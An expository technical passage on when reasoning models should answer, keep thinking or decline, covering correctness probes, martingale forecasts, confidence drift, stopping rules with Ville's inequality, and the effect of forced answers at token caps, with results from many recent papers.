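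Davidov and colleagues label every token of a finished chain by whether the chain's final answer was right. If many chains pass through similar hidden states and 40% of them end right, the probe learns to output about 0.4 for those states, which is the final-answer probability. Suppose the counting model reaches the correct answer, 401, and then returns to 467. Davidov and colleagues would label the whole chain wrong, while Zhang and colleagues would label the piece that ends in 401 right.

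Liu and Wang also trained a classifier on hidden states, but its labels record when the forced answer first matches the model's own final answer and continues to match it. These labels require no answer key, but a chain that settles early on a wrong answer gets the same labels as one that settles early on a right answer, so the classifier's output estimates neither probability. *Prune to Probe* (2026) proposes another test of whether an answer is stable and warns against using that test to verify correctness.

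### Phrases and token counts

Outsiders who can see a chain can measure its wording. Pandey and colleagues built a list of phrases for each model from 90 of its chains, without needing to know which answers were right. They sorted common phrases into those that express doubt, such as "maybe", and those that introduce a check, such as "let me check". Their score divides the number of doubt phrases by one more than the number of checking phrases, so a chain with six doubt phrases and two checking phrases scores 6/3 = 2.

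Across seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, chains with no doubt phrases were right 96% of the time, compared with about 80% for all chains. These chains made up a quarter of the total, but the share ranged from 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to under 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both services return summaries of the chains, so the difference may partly reflect how each provider condenses them. The result applies only to finished chains. Nearly every chain is free of doubt in its first line, so a policy cannot apply the same test partway through without refitting it.

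A single phrase is weak evidence. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that "wait" and "but" are among the most common markers both before and after the point where a model settles on its answer. Hedging in the final reply is even weaker evidence. Researchers often score such signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.56 for hedging in replies, while Pandey and colleagues' phrase score averaged 0.75 on their own benchmarks.

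Counting tokens takes no extra computation, and token count can work well as a signal on familiar questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.93 on MATH-500 across eight models. When the researchers applied the same signal to a benchmark they had not fitted it to, its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 for every model, and it transferred worse than any other signal they measured. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong chain was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark, but the two groups overlapped too much for length alone to show whether an individual chain was right.

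While a chain is running, a policy has access only to the chain's length so far. But a designer can look up past chains that reached, say, 8,000 tokens. The share that ended with a correct answer estimates the final-answer probability at that point. If the designer forced each of those chains to answer at 8,000 tokens, the share of correct answers would estimate the current-answer probability.

### Why an exact forecast has no drift

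Zhou and colleagues call the current-answer probability, p, the "commitment" and the final-answer probability, q, the "verdict". If the model must eventually submit an answer and tokens are free, answering now is better when p is greater than q. Zhou and colleagues prove that even a good estimate of q is not sufficient on its own, so a stopping rule cannot rely on q falling when further thinking is doing harm.

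Suppose q is exact, meaning that it is the true chance of a right final answer given everything the model has written so far. The next stretch of thinking can go in several ways. With probability w₁ it leads to a state where the forecast is q₁, with probability w₂ to one where it is q₂, and so on. To find the chance that the chain ends right, we multiply the probability of each path by the chance of ending right from there, and add the results:

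w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … = q

The left side is the average of the next forecast, and the right side is the current forecast. The forecast can therefore jump up or down, but its average change is zero. If q is 0.5, for example, the next stretch might raise it to 0.8 with probability 0.4 or lower it to 0.3 with probability 0.6, for an average of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

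The proof holds whether or not thinking helps. If the model is likely to overwrite a right answer, an exact q is already lower for that reason. A flat forecast is therefore not evidence that further thinking is harmless.

The probability p that the current answer is right can drift as the model thinks. When the chain ends, the current answer is the final answer, so p must move on average to q, the probability that the final answer will be right. The expected change is q − p. If p is 0.75 and q is 0.5, continuing to the end of the chain will lower the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points on average.

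Real probes are not exact, and their outputs can drift for other reasons. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an early clue points to the right outcome 80% of the time. A probe that has the clue as input outputs 80% when the clue is favorable, then 50% if the next hidden state no longer contains the clue. Both numbers are correct given the probe's input, but the fall was predictable. When the researchers trained real probes, the final-answer probe's movements were about as predictable as the current-answer probe's. They could not tell whether lost information or estimation error was responsible.

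### A misleading hint in the middle of a chain

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues deliberately made the two probabilities diverge. They took 90 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning chains on MATH-500 where a forced answer was right. At each point, they inserted a sentence in the model's voice that claimed to correct an earlier error and gave a wrong answer. For 60 of the points, this was the model's most frequent wrong answer to that problem. For the other 30, it was the right answer plus one.

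When the model had to answer immediately after the hint, it was right 32.2% of the time and repeated the hint's wrong answer 64.4% of the time. When it continued thinking, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% from the same points without the hint.

Before the hint, answering immediately was slightly better than continuing, because the forced answers were all correct and 5.6% of them became wrong when the model continued. After the hint, continuing was far better, even though the final-answer probability had changed by less than one percentage point. The current-answer probability alone would also have been misleading. At λ = 1 and r = 0.2, answering after the hint is worth −0.36 on average, so a policy based only on that probability would decline and score 0.2. Continuing is worth 0.87 before subtracting the penalty for token use.

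The specific wrong answer seems to have caused the drop. When the researchers inserted a sentence that only called the current answer incorrect, forced answers were still right 91.7% of the time. A forced answer may partly repeat the last answer mentioned in the text. That would make it a poor guide to what the model would conclude with more time, but it is still the answer a policy would submit if it stopped there. The experiment covers one small model and planted text, so it does not show how often the two probabilities differ this much in ordinary chains, though the same paper's accuracy curves are relevant to that question.

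### What each choice requires

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with two chains. Both have a final-answer probability of 50%, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first chain and a 25% chance in the second. The table gives the value of each choice at λ = 1 and r = 0.2.

| | First chain | Second chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current-answer probability | 75% | 25% |
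| Final-answer probability | 50% | 50% |
| Answer now | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Decline now | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Finish and always submit | 0, less tokens | 0, less tokens |
| Finish, then submit only if a perfect check passes | 0.6, less tokens | 0.6, less tokens |

The last row is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, because the model submits the right answers and declines the rest. Without a check, the model should answer now in the first chain and decline in the second. If a perfect check will be available at the end, finishing is better than answering now in the first chain only if the penalty for the remaining tokens is less than 0.1, and better than declining in the second only if it is less than 0.4.

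A check such as a program's test suite may also work on a forced answer. Running the check immediately in the first chain would be worth at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is more than finishing the chain is worth. In the second chain, the model could test its current answer first and continue only if that answer fails.

Most policies have no perfect check on the final answer, only some confidence in it. If that confidence will be 90% half the time and 10% the other half, finishing is worth 0.5 before deducting for tokens. If it will always be 50%, finishing is worth only 0.2. q can be 50% now in both situations, so q alone does not determine the value of continuing.

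A policy should answer only if the current-answer probability is above the one-shot threshold, which is 60% here. It can estimate this probability from forced answers, after checking how often answers at each confidence level are right, or from a probe like Zhang and colleagues'. A decision to continue requires the final-answer probability, an estimate of how well later evidence will separate right answers from wrong ones, and the price of the remaining tokens. Declining requires both sets of estimates, because it is best only when neither answering nor continuing is worth more than r. A low final-answer probability alone doesn't justify declining, since the model may already have a good answer that it would lose by continuing.

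One forecaster can supply both probabilities. *Re-FORC* (2025) predicts the average reward after any given number of further thinking tokens. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, its prediction for zero further tokens is the probability that the current answer is right, and its prediction for many further tokens approximates the probability that the final answer will be right. Zhou and colleagues instead trained two probes on the same hidden states with different labels, one for each probability. For their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the final-answer estimates were less reliable, with an average gap of 0.138 between stated probability and actual results, compared with 0.074 for current answers.

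## Why longer chains may drift toward an answer

A model that would decline a question after 500 tokens of thinking may submit an answer after 5,000. The extra thinking may have found good reasons for the answer, or it may only have made the model more confident. Counting submitted answers can't distinguish the two. Good reasons would justify letting chains run longer, but if the model only became more confident, that would justify ending them sooner.

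### Drift that does no harm

Suppose a model has a candidate answer to each of 80 questions, and each candidate has a 60% chance of being right. The model's confidence is accurate, and it submits an answer only when it is at least 80% sure, so at first it submits nothing. It then uses some tokens to check its candidates, which raises its confidence to 90% on 40 questions and lowers it to 30% on the other 40. Further checks on the doubtful 40 raise 10 of them to 90% and lower the other 30 to 10%. Submissions have risen from 0 to 40 to 50, and 45 of the 50 are right, as 90% confidence implies.

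Average confidence across the 80 candidates is still 60%. Informative thinking pushes beliefs toward 0 or 1, so more of them end up above a high threshold and more end up near 0. Thirty candidates now have a 10% chance each of being right, so a policy with a lower exit would have good reason to decline those questions.

If the model can switch candidates, its confidence in whichever answer is ahead also rises on average. With the yes-or-no checks that are right 70% of the time, confidence rises from 50% to 96.7%, and accuracy rises with it.

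Drift is harmful when confidence rises and accuracy does not. To detect it, a designer can force the model to answer at several points in the same chains and compare average confidence with accuracy at each point. If confidence rises from 60% to 90% and accuracy from 60% to 88%, the added reasoning was useful, but if accuracy stays at 60%, it only made the model more confident.

The comparison has to follow the same chains, because accuracy among chains that are still running can fall simply because correct chains finish early. Zhou and colleagues found that it fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens for their 1.5-billion-parameter model. The chains that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but those that finished early were mostly right, and losing them lowered the average by 16.8 points. Chains that kept running improved in all 11 settings the researchers tried, although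 in one the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a decline.

### Many chances to cross a threshold

If a policy has an upper exit for submitting an answer but no lower exit for declining, noise in the confidence readings can push it only toward submitting. After a reading that is too low, the model continues and the policy checks again later, but a reading that is too high ends the chain with a submission.

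Suppose the model's answer is wrong, and each check has a 2% chance of giving a reading above the threshold. Over 40 independent checks, the chance of at least one such reading is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. But real checks on a chain are not independent. If all 40 readings always crossed the threshold together, the chance would stay at 2%. However the readings depend on each other, the chance cannot exceed 40 × 2% = 80%.

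An exact forecast is much less likely to mislead. Suppose the forecast for a fixed claim, such as "the final answer will be right", starts at 20%, and we stop when it first reaches 90% or when the chain ends. Because an exact forecast has no drift, its average value at the stopping point is still 20%. If it reaches 90% with probability P, those cases contribute at least 0.9P to the average, so P is at most 0.2/0.9, or about 22%, no matter how many checks there are. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

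A score can be calibrated at each check taken alone and still mislead a policy that submits an answer the first time its score reaches 90%. Imagine 100 questions on which the model has 20 right answers and 80 wrong ones. At any single check, 72% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones score 90%. That makes 14.4 right answers and 1.6 wrong ones on average, so 90% of the answers with that score are right. After 40 independent checks, nearly all 20 right answers have scored 90% at least once, but so have about 44 of the 80 wrong ones. The policy is then right only 31% of the time. This happens because each score is calculated without using the earlier ones, whereas an exact forecast would take all the earlier low scores into account.

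Letting the model decline when a reading is low enough makes it less likely to submit a wrong answer. If each check on a wrong answer also has a 10% chance of such a reading, the chance of a false submission over 40 checks falls from 55% to 17%.

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) uses Ville's inequality to control these repeated chances. In its method, an imaginary gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and, at each chunk of reasoning, bets that a signal such as answer stability will be above its own slow-moving trend. If the signal does not tend to be above the trend, the fortune does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The policy submits when the fortune reaches the chosen level. A second gambler bets that the signal will fall, and the policy declines if that bet pays off first.

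Lee and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only the signal. If a model grows more confident in a wrong answer as it reasons, the signal may really be rising, and the method is then correct to detect a rise. The method protects against noise but not against a steady rise in unfounded confidence.

*Active Spiking Perception* (2026), a paper on recognizing three-dimensional shapes, uses a simpler remedy. It calibrates the score at the moment the rule stops, instead of at every step. Each past case then supplies a single score, so the measured error rate already accounts for the repeated chances. The method assumes that new cases resemble the past ones.

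A designer can test whether repeated checks cause wrong submissions by replaying a stopping rule on the same stored chains, first with a check every 2,000 tokens and then every 250. If noise is responsible, the wrong-submission rate should rise with the number of checks. If the rate hardly changes, the cause is probably in the chains themselves.

### An early guess that gathers support

Once a model has written down a tentative guess, later steps may build on it instead of testing it.

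Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, looked for this in chains from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. They gave the model factual questions and no search tool, and told it to answer only when sure. When asked what year a researcher received an honor from an AI association, the model declined at low reasoning effort. At high effort it began with "maybe in 2005", mentioned a CV and a web page that it could not open, and then wrote that it was "fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. On SimpleQA, 95.0% of the errors that appeared only at higher effort were on questions the model had declined at lower effort.

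The researchers also located where each wrong final answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. They read this as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. But the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer typically appeared after about three times as many tokens, with more text following it. The researchers also reported positions only for wrong answers, and right answers might recur in the same way.

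Questions about arbitrary facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, are a good place to look for harmful drift, because thinking adds little. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a model has no information about such a fact, further computation cannot supply any. If the model's confidence still rises, it does so without evidence. The proof does not apply when the model learned the fact but has trouble recalling it, and longer thinking may then help.

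Other work describes a similar pattern. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that most errors begin early in a chain, and that the model then writes many more steps that are individually plausible and consistent with the first mistake. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that when models reflect on their work, they mostly confirm it and rarely change the final answer. That finding is weak evidence of bias, because rarely changing an answer is harmless if the answer is usually right.

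*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for such a bias statistically. Properly revised beliefs, like exact forecasts, have no predictable drift. The researchers asked six models to answer forecasting questions, judge contested opinions from an online debate forum, and decide whether a conference should accept a paper. At each step of the reasoning, GPT-4o rated the expressed belief from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line predicting the change in belief from the belief before it, and used the line's slope as their score. With a slope of 0.1, two beliefs that start 0.5 apart are on average 0.05 further apart after one step.

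The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt that used a chain of thought. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting, 0.086 on paper decisions and 0.103 on contested opinions. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings can't explain the result, because an error in the starting belief tends to lower the slope.

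A positive slope can still be harmless. If a model first states 60% when 80% is justified, a good chain will move the belief further in the direction it already leaned, making the slope positive and the final belief more accurate. In forecasting, however, the setups with scores further from zero also made worse predictions, which suggests that entrenchment did some harm there. He et al. included DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, but did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning.

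A chain can also distort the measurement of a model's confidence. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied models that answer questions about images. In one example the right length was 2 inches and the model answered 3. Its confidence in "3" rose sharply as the chain converged on that number, before the model gave its final answer. By then the token probabilities used to measure confidence mostly reflected whether the answer matched the chain. Across their tests, reasoning usually raised accuracy but made these probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among ten separately generated answers remained a reliable guide to correctness.

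Length alone doesn't seem to cause the rise. Welch and colleagues found that confidence was lower on average for longer chains. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes experiments in which removing or inserting certain phrases changed the length of the reasoning considerably. Responses of similar length had almost the same average confidence in every version, and changes in length weren't consistently related to changes in confidence.

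Other evidence suggests that chains often stay open to correction. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which their 1.5-billion-parameter model had the right answer to a mathematics problem, and ran four new continuations from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, but at 348 points all four continuations kept the right answer. Most of the losses came from a few problems. At the 12 points whose original chains had ended wrong, only 47.9% of new continuations kept the right answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points. On arithmetic written out step by step, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that models settled on the right answer late. A model could sometimes give the right answer at the start, but answers forced later in the chain were often wrong again.

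A designer can test for self-conditioning by comparing existing chains with fresh ones on the same questions. Suppose the original chains' confidence rises from 60% to 95%, but their accuracy stays at 60% and fresh chains still reach the same answers 60% of the time. The extra confidence must come from the text already written. If their accuracy also rises to 95%, the original chains contain something useful that the fresh ones often lack.

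### The hypothesis lock-in model

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) formalizes the idea of an early guess. A reasoning model first draws a hypothesis, h₀, based on the question. It then writes a chain in which every token depends on the question, h₀ and the earlier tokens. Finally, it gives an answer and a stated confidence.

The model measures consistency by the share of tokens that support h₀. It assumes that each new token is at least as likely to support h₀ as the one before, so consistency never falls on average. It also assumes that confidence rises with consistency. Accuracy depends only on whether h₀ was right, which the rest of the chain cannot change. If h₀ is right 60% of the time and confidence rises from 60% to 95%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 0 to 35 percentage points.

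This conclusion follows mostly from the assumptions. If a chain can never replace its first hypothesis, thinking cannot help, and any increase in confidence is harmful. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise a hypothesis partway through.

A test of the idea used 47 questions with tempting wrong answers. One is how long a frog takes to climb a 10-meter wall if it gains 3 meters each day and slips back 2 each night. The answer is 8 days, but many people say 10. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with average confidence calculated by adding the reported gap to the reported accuracy.

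| Reasoning budget | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Reported calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

These results do not support lock-in. The model was already about 95% confident with no reasoning at all. With the heavy budget, its confidence was 3 percentage points higher and its accuracy 28 points higher, so the gap between the two halved. The reported calibration error fell from 0.104 at the light budget to 0.050 at the medium and 0.015 at the heavy, whereas lock-in predicts that it should eventually rise. Hiremath and Hiremath describe the pattern as partly consistent with their theory, because calibration error was highest at a light budget. But the standard deviation at the medium budget was 0.049,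 about as large as the calibration error itself.

The last two columns also contradict each other. To compute calibration error, the researchers group answers by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those differences, weighted by group size. Overconfident and underconfident groups can cancel out in the overall gap but not in the calibration error, so the error can never be smaller than the gap. With no reasoning, the reported error is 0.044 and the gap is 0.493, which cannot both be right for the same set of responses.

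The data have other problems. The researchers could use only 42% of the responses, and a model that was unsure may have been more likely to give a reply they couldn't score. They also set the budgets with instructions, from "answer directly" to working through several approaches, rather than fixing the number of tokens. Their main evidence that errors persist is that the model repeated some wrong answers after a little reasoning. For example, it wrongly answered "yes" to a logic question with full confidence both times.

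A fair test of lock-in would be to plant a wrong guess at the start of a chain. If lock-in occurs, the guess should usually survive, and confidence in it should grow with the chain's length. When Zhou and colleagues planted a wrong answer in the middle of a chain, only 5.0% of continuations ended with it. This is evidence against lock-in on the latest guess, but the model had already reached the right answer by then. The earlier text may have led the model back to that answer, which would itself be a form of self-conditioning.

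### Rewards that never favor declining

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which has the model try many problems and strengthens whatever earns reward. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, as in plain benchmark accuracy, training never favors declining. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to decline, even on questions with no answer.

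This explains why a model might answer too often, but it does not by itself explain why the model would answer more often after thinking longer. Possibly the model declines when it has no answer to submit, and a longer chain gives it more time to come up with one. Zhao and colleagues found that new errors came mostly from previously declined questions. This fits that account, but it also fits self-conditioning, and they leave the cause open. But two of their 14 models, Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, declined more when they thought longer.

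The model's confidence in its newly submitted answers can help separate the two explanations. If the reward is responsible, the model may submit an answer that it gives only a 15% chance of being correct, because a poor guess still earns more reward on average than declining. If self-conditioning is responsible, the model's confidence should rise before it submits. The 2005 example looks more like self-conditioning, though training could also have taught the model to sound sure.

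A more direct test is to train two copies of a model identically, except that only one loses points for wrong answers, and run both at the same budgets. If the copy without the penalty answers more questions as its budget grows, and the other does so only when its accuracy improves, the reward is a cause of the drift. If both drift in the same way, something other than the reward must explain it.

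### Answers forced at the cap

A token cap can make an undecided model submit an answer even if its confidence never rises. Suppose a chain reaches the cap with a 45% chance that its current answer is right. At λ = 1 and r = 0.2, submitting is worth −0.1 and declining is worth 0.2. A system that forces an answer at the cap takes the worse option, and its records may show only that the model answered.

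Letting the system decline partway through a chain does not fully solve this. In Lee and colleagues' method, if the budget runs out before there is enough evidence to submit or to decline, the system submits its current answer.

In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a cap of 4,096 tokens cut off 44% of chains, compared with 11% for a cap of 16,384. These cut-off chains can make long thinking look worse than it is. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points for each additional 512 tokens of chain length, but by only 2.4 points among chains that ended on their own.

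To test whether forced answers are the cause, a system should record whether each chain ended on its own, crossed a threshold or hit the cap. If wrong submissions are concentrated among the chains that hit the cap, and disappear when the policy declines the capped chains below the one-shot threshold, then forced answers caused them. Raising the cap should reduce the number of forced answers, so if a model submits more wrong answers as its cap rises, forced answers are unlikely to be the main reason.

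### How people's standards change as they work

People also become more willing to submit doubtful answers as they work, often because they lower their standards. The psychologist Rakefet Ackerman proposed this in *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014). Participants looked for one word that forms a phrase with each of three given words, and rated their confidence every 15 seconds. Their confidence usually grew as they worked, yet they were less confident in the slow answers they submitted than in the quick ones. In Ackerman's model, the confidence people require before answering falls over time, and they also limit how long they will spend. When participants could say "I don't know", they said it for the problems that had taken them longest.

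*It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) adds a second stopping point to the model, a low level of confidence at which people opt out. Across three experiments with 596 participants, people opted out at about the same confidence whether they had been thinking for a short or a long time. On word analogies, their average confidence in the answers they withheld was between 30% and 39%, depending on the group, while the confidence they required to submit an answer fell with time. On general knowledge questions, such as the year of a historical event, the confidence required to submit stayed roughly flat, and people who could say "I don't know" did so 41% of the time.

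An older explanation for the low confidence of slow answers is that people take the effort itself as a sign that they may be wrong. Ackerman argues that this would produce a stronger link between time and confidence than appears in experiments.

The human results suggest also measuring the average confidence of the answers that reasoning models submit late in a chain. If a model lowers its standard for answering as the chain grows, these answers would be less confident than early ones, and lowering the standard may be the right policy when slow progress is a sign of a hard question. If the late answers are as confident as the early ones but less often right, the model's confidence has drifted.

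## What more thinking does to accuracy, confidence and the answer rate

A larger budget can change a model's shares of right answers, wrong answers and declined questions all at once. Suppose a model answers 10 of 30 questions at a small budget and gets all 10 right, then answers 20 at a larger budget and gets 17 right. Its selective accuracy has fallen from 100% to 85%, but its score at λ = 1 and r = 0 has risen from 10 to 14. Of the ten extra answers, 70% were right, which is above the one-shot threshold of 50%. The share of extra answers that are right varies widely between tasks, which is one reason experiments on thinking budgets seem to disagree.

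### Accuracy among answered questions

Jurayj and colleagues saw selective accuracy fall in this way on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They ran two open 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, at budgets of up to 8,000 tokens, and submitted an answer only if the model's confidence exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

With a threshold of 0, the models answered every problem, and accuracy rose with the budget. With a threshold of 0.95, they submitted few answers at small budgets, but those were very accurate. At larger budgets they submitted more answers, but selective accuracy sometimes fell.

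The researchers tracked the R1 model's confidence in each answer as the budget grew, to see whether long thinking was making it abandon right answers. Its average confidence in right answers rose, even as it solved more problems. That doesn't rule out harm, because confidence in wrong answers could have risen too. The scores are better evidence, and at Jeopardy Odds the 0.95 threshold improved both models' scores dramatically compared with answering everything. The two models were about equally accurate when they had to answer every problem, but with the threshold the R1 model scored much higher at large budgets.

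The sample is tiny, though. If a model answers only six problems, one error lowers its selective accuracy by 17 points.

### Accuracy among unfinished chains

Accuracy among the chains still running often falls as the token budget grows, partly because chains with correct answers tend to finish first. For example, four chains might be running at 2,000 tokens, three of them with the correct answer so far. If two of those three finish by 3,000 tokens, only one of the two remaining chains is correct. Accuracy among running chains has then dropped from 75% to 50%, even though no chain has changed its answer.

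Zhou and colleagues split such a drop into two parts. Let M(T) be the accuracy at T tokens of all chains still running then, and let T′ be a later point. Let M(T, T′) be the accuracy at T of only those chains that go on to reach T′. Then

M(T′) − M(T) = [M(T′) − M(T, T′)] + [M(T, T′) − M(T)].

The equation always holds because the M(T, T′) terms cancel. The left bracket compares the same chains at two points in time, so it measures the effect of the extra thinking on their answers. The right bracket measures the effect of other chains finishing and leaving the average. In the example, the left bracket is 0 and the right is −25 points.

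The researchers applied this to competition mathematics and added up the changes over the 512-token intervals from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. The table gives the results in percentage points. Its bottom row covers 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

| Model | Change in the curve | Change within the same chains | Change from chains finishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
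| R1-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Qwen 1.5B, longer budget | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

Wherever the curve fell, chains finishing lowered it more than gains within the remaining chains raised it. The estimates are rough. The 95% interval for the 7B model's gain runs from 12.6 to 27.9 points, and the interval for the longer budget includes zero.

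The 20.0 points also don't measure any single group's gain, because each 512-token interval has fewer chains than the one before. When the researchers followed fixed groups across all budgets, accuracy stayed flat or rose. In the last interval, it changed by −0.7 points for the 1.5B model and +2.1 for the 7B model, and neither change was clearly different from zero. By then, the extra thinking had mostly stopped helping but did no noticeable harm.

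These gains are compatible with the average loss of 3.6 points when the 1.5B model continued from a right answer. If 50 of 100 running chains have a right answer, a 3.6% loss means about two of them would become wrong. Accuracy across the 100 would still rise if three of the 50 wrong chains reached a right answer.

Because losses are rare, a stopping rule can improve accuracy only a little. On stored chains, the 1.5B model was right 77.3% of the time with its full budget and used 2,808 tokens on average. An oracle with access to the right answers, stopping each chain at its best point, would have reached 79.1% with 1,713 tokens. For the 7B model, the oracle raised accuracy from 77.5% to 80.0%. For the 1.5B model, the researchers also replayed 44 rules that a real system could use, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

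The oracle could not decline to answer, and that option would have raised the score far more than stopping early did. At λ = 1 and r = 0, submitting every answer at the full budget scores 54.6 points per 100 questions, and oracle stopping raises this to 58.2. A perfect rule that let every chain finish and declined only the wrong answers would score 77.3. No real rule can do that, but the gap suggests that a designer who wants a better score should work first on telling right answers from wrong ones, since early stopping mainly saves tokens.

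### Forcing an answer at the cap

Chains that finish on their own are mostly right, so the ones still running at a cap are those working on difficult problems. Chen and Li (2026) measured what happens when a system makes those chains answer in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*. They gave Qwen3-8B 500 math problems from the DAPO collection, with a cap of about 4,000 tokens. Without intervention, the model answered 7.6% of the problems correctly and 0.4% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the other 92%.

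They then reserved part of the budget for the answer and closed the model's thinking when it had used up the rest. Right answers rose to 28.6% and wrong ones to 10.6%. (The remaining 60.8% still produced no valid answer, because the model ran out of tokens again or broke the answer format.)

Forcing an answer therefore added 21.0 right answers and 10.2 wrong ones per 100 problems. If giving no answer is worth 0, forcing is better as long as 21.0 is more than 10.2 × λ, so the break-even error penalty λ is about 2.1. At that penalty, the one-shot threshold is 67%, which is also the share of the extra answers that were right. If an unanswered problem instead goes to a fallback worth r, each extra right answer gains only 1 − r and each extra wrong one loses λ + r. With r = 0.2, the break-even penalty falls to about 1.4.

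The same calculation gives very different results on other problems and at a higher cap. The researchers used 300 problems from Omni-MATH, a harder set.

| Problems and cap | Right / wrong without forcing | Right / wrong with forcing | Extra answers that were right | Break-even λ at r = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAPO, 4,000 | 7.6% / 0.4% | 28.6% / 10.6% | 67% | 2.1 |
| DAPO, 8,000 | 35.4% / 0.8% | 53.2% / 14.6% | 56% | 1.3 |
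| Omni-MATH, 4,000 | 10.0% / 1.7% | 22.7% / 18.7% | 43% | 0.7 |
| Omni-MATH, 8,000 | 17.7% / 5.0% | 31.0% / 31.3% | 34% | 0.5 |

On Omni-MATH, giving no answer when the cap is reached is better than forcing one, even at λ = 1. Doubling the cap also made the forced answers less reliable on both sets. The effect Zhou and colleagues measured probably explains this, since a higher cap lets more of the easier chains finish and leaves harder ones to be forced.

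Giving no answer at the token cap is a crude way to decline, but the answers the model does finish can be accurate. On DAPO with the 8,000-token cap, 97.8% of the answers the model finished without being forced to were right. However, this method leaves many problems unanswered, and the model still uses the whole token budget on each of them.

For Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller model, forcing added many more right answers for each wrong one. On DAPO at 4,000 tokens it added 20.4 right answers and 2.4 wrong ones, so the break-even error cost was 8.5. Designers therefore have to measure this ratio for their own model, questions and cap. They also need to decide how much leaving a question unanswered is worth before they look at the results, because a benchmark that reports plain accuracy will always favor forcing.

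### Factual questions

On questions about obscure facts, thinking cannot supply information the model lacks, and longer chains often add more wrong answers than right ones.

Zhao and colleagues gave 14 models the same factual questions at several thinking budgets, without search. They counted right, wrong and declined answers as shares of all questions, so that reasoning chains that finished early could not distort the comparison. On 800 questions from SimpleQA, the share answered wrongly rose in some cases and fell in others.

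| Model | How thinking increased | Change in wrong answers, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | Low to high effort | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | Low to high effort | More than +15 |
| o3-mini | Low to high effort | +12 |
| GPT-5 | Low to high effort | +9 |
| Grok-3 mini | Low to high effort | −4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 530 to 1,580 tokens | More than −12 |

At low effort, GPT-5 answered 41.4% of the questions correctly and 14.9% incorrectly, and declined the other 43.7%. At high effort, it answered about 24% of all questions incorrectly. Its F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and selective accuracy, stayed at around 52%. Together these figures imply that accuracy at high effort was about 43% or 44%, so the model attempted about 11 more questions in every 100 and got about two more right. Its score at λ = 1 fell from 26.5 to about 20.

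The two models that gave fewer wrong answers after thinking longer did so mostly by declining to answer. Of the errors Grok-3 mini avoided, 93.1% became refusals to answer and only 6.9% became correct answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, declining accounted for 88.8% of the avoided errors. Longer thinking mostly changed how often models attempted an answer, raising the rate in some and lowering it in others.

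For Gemini 2.5 Flash, part of the change came from unfinished thinking. With a budget of 256 tokens, it reached the limit while still trying to recall one suspect's bond amount, so it declined to answer. With 512 tokens, it finished thinking and gave a confident wrong answer.

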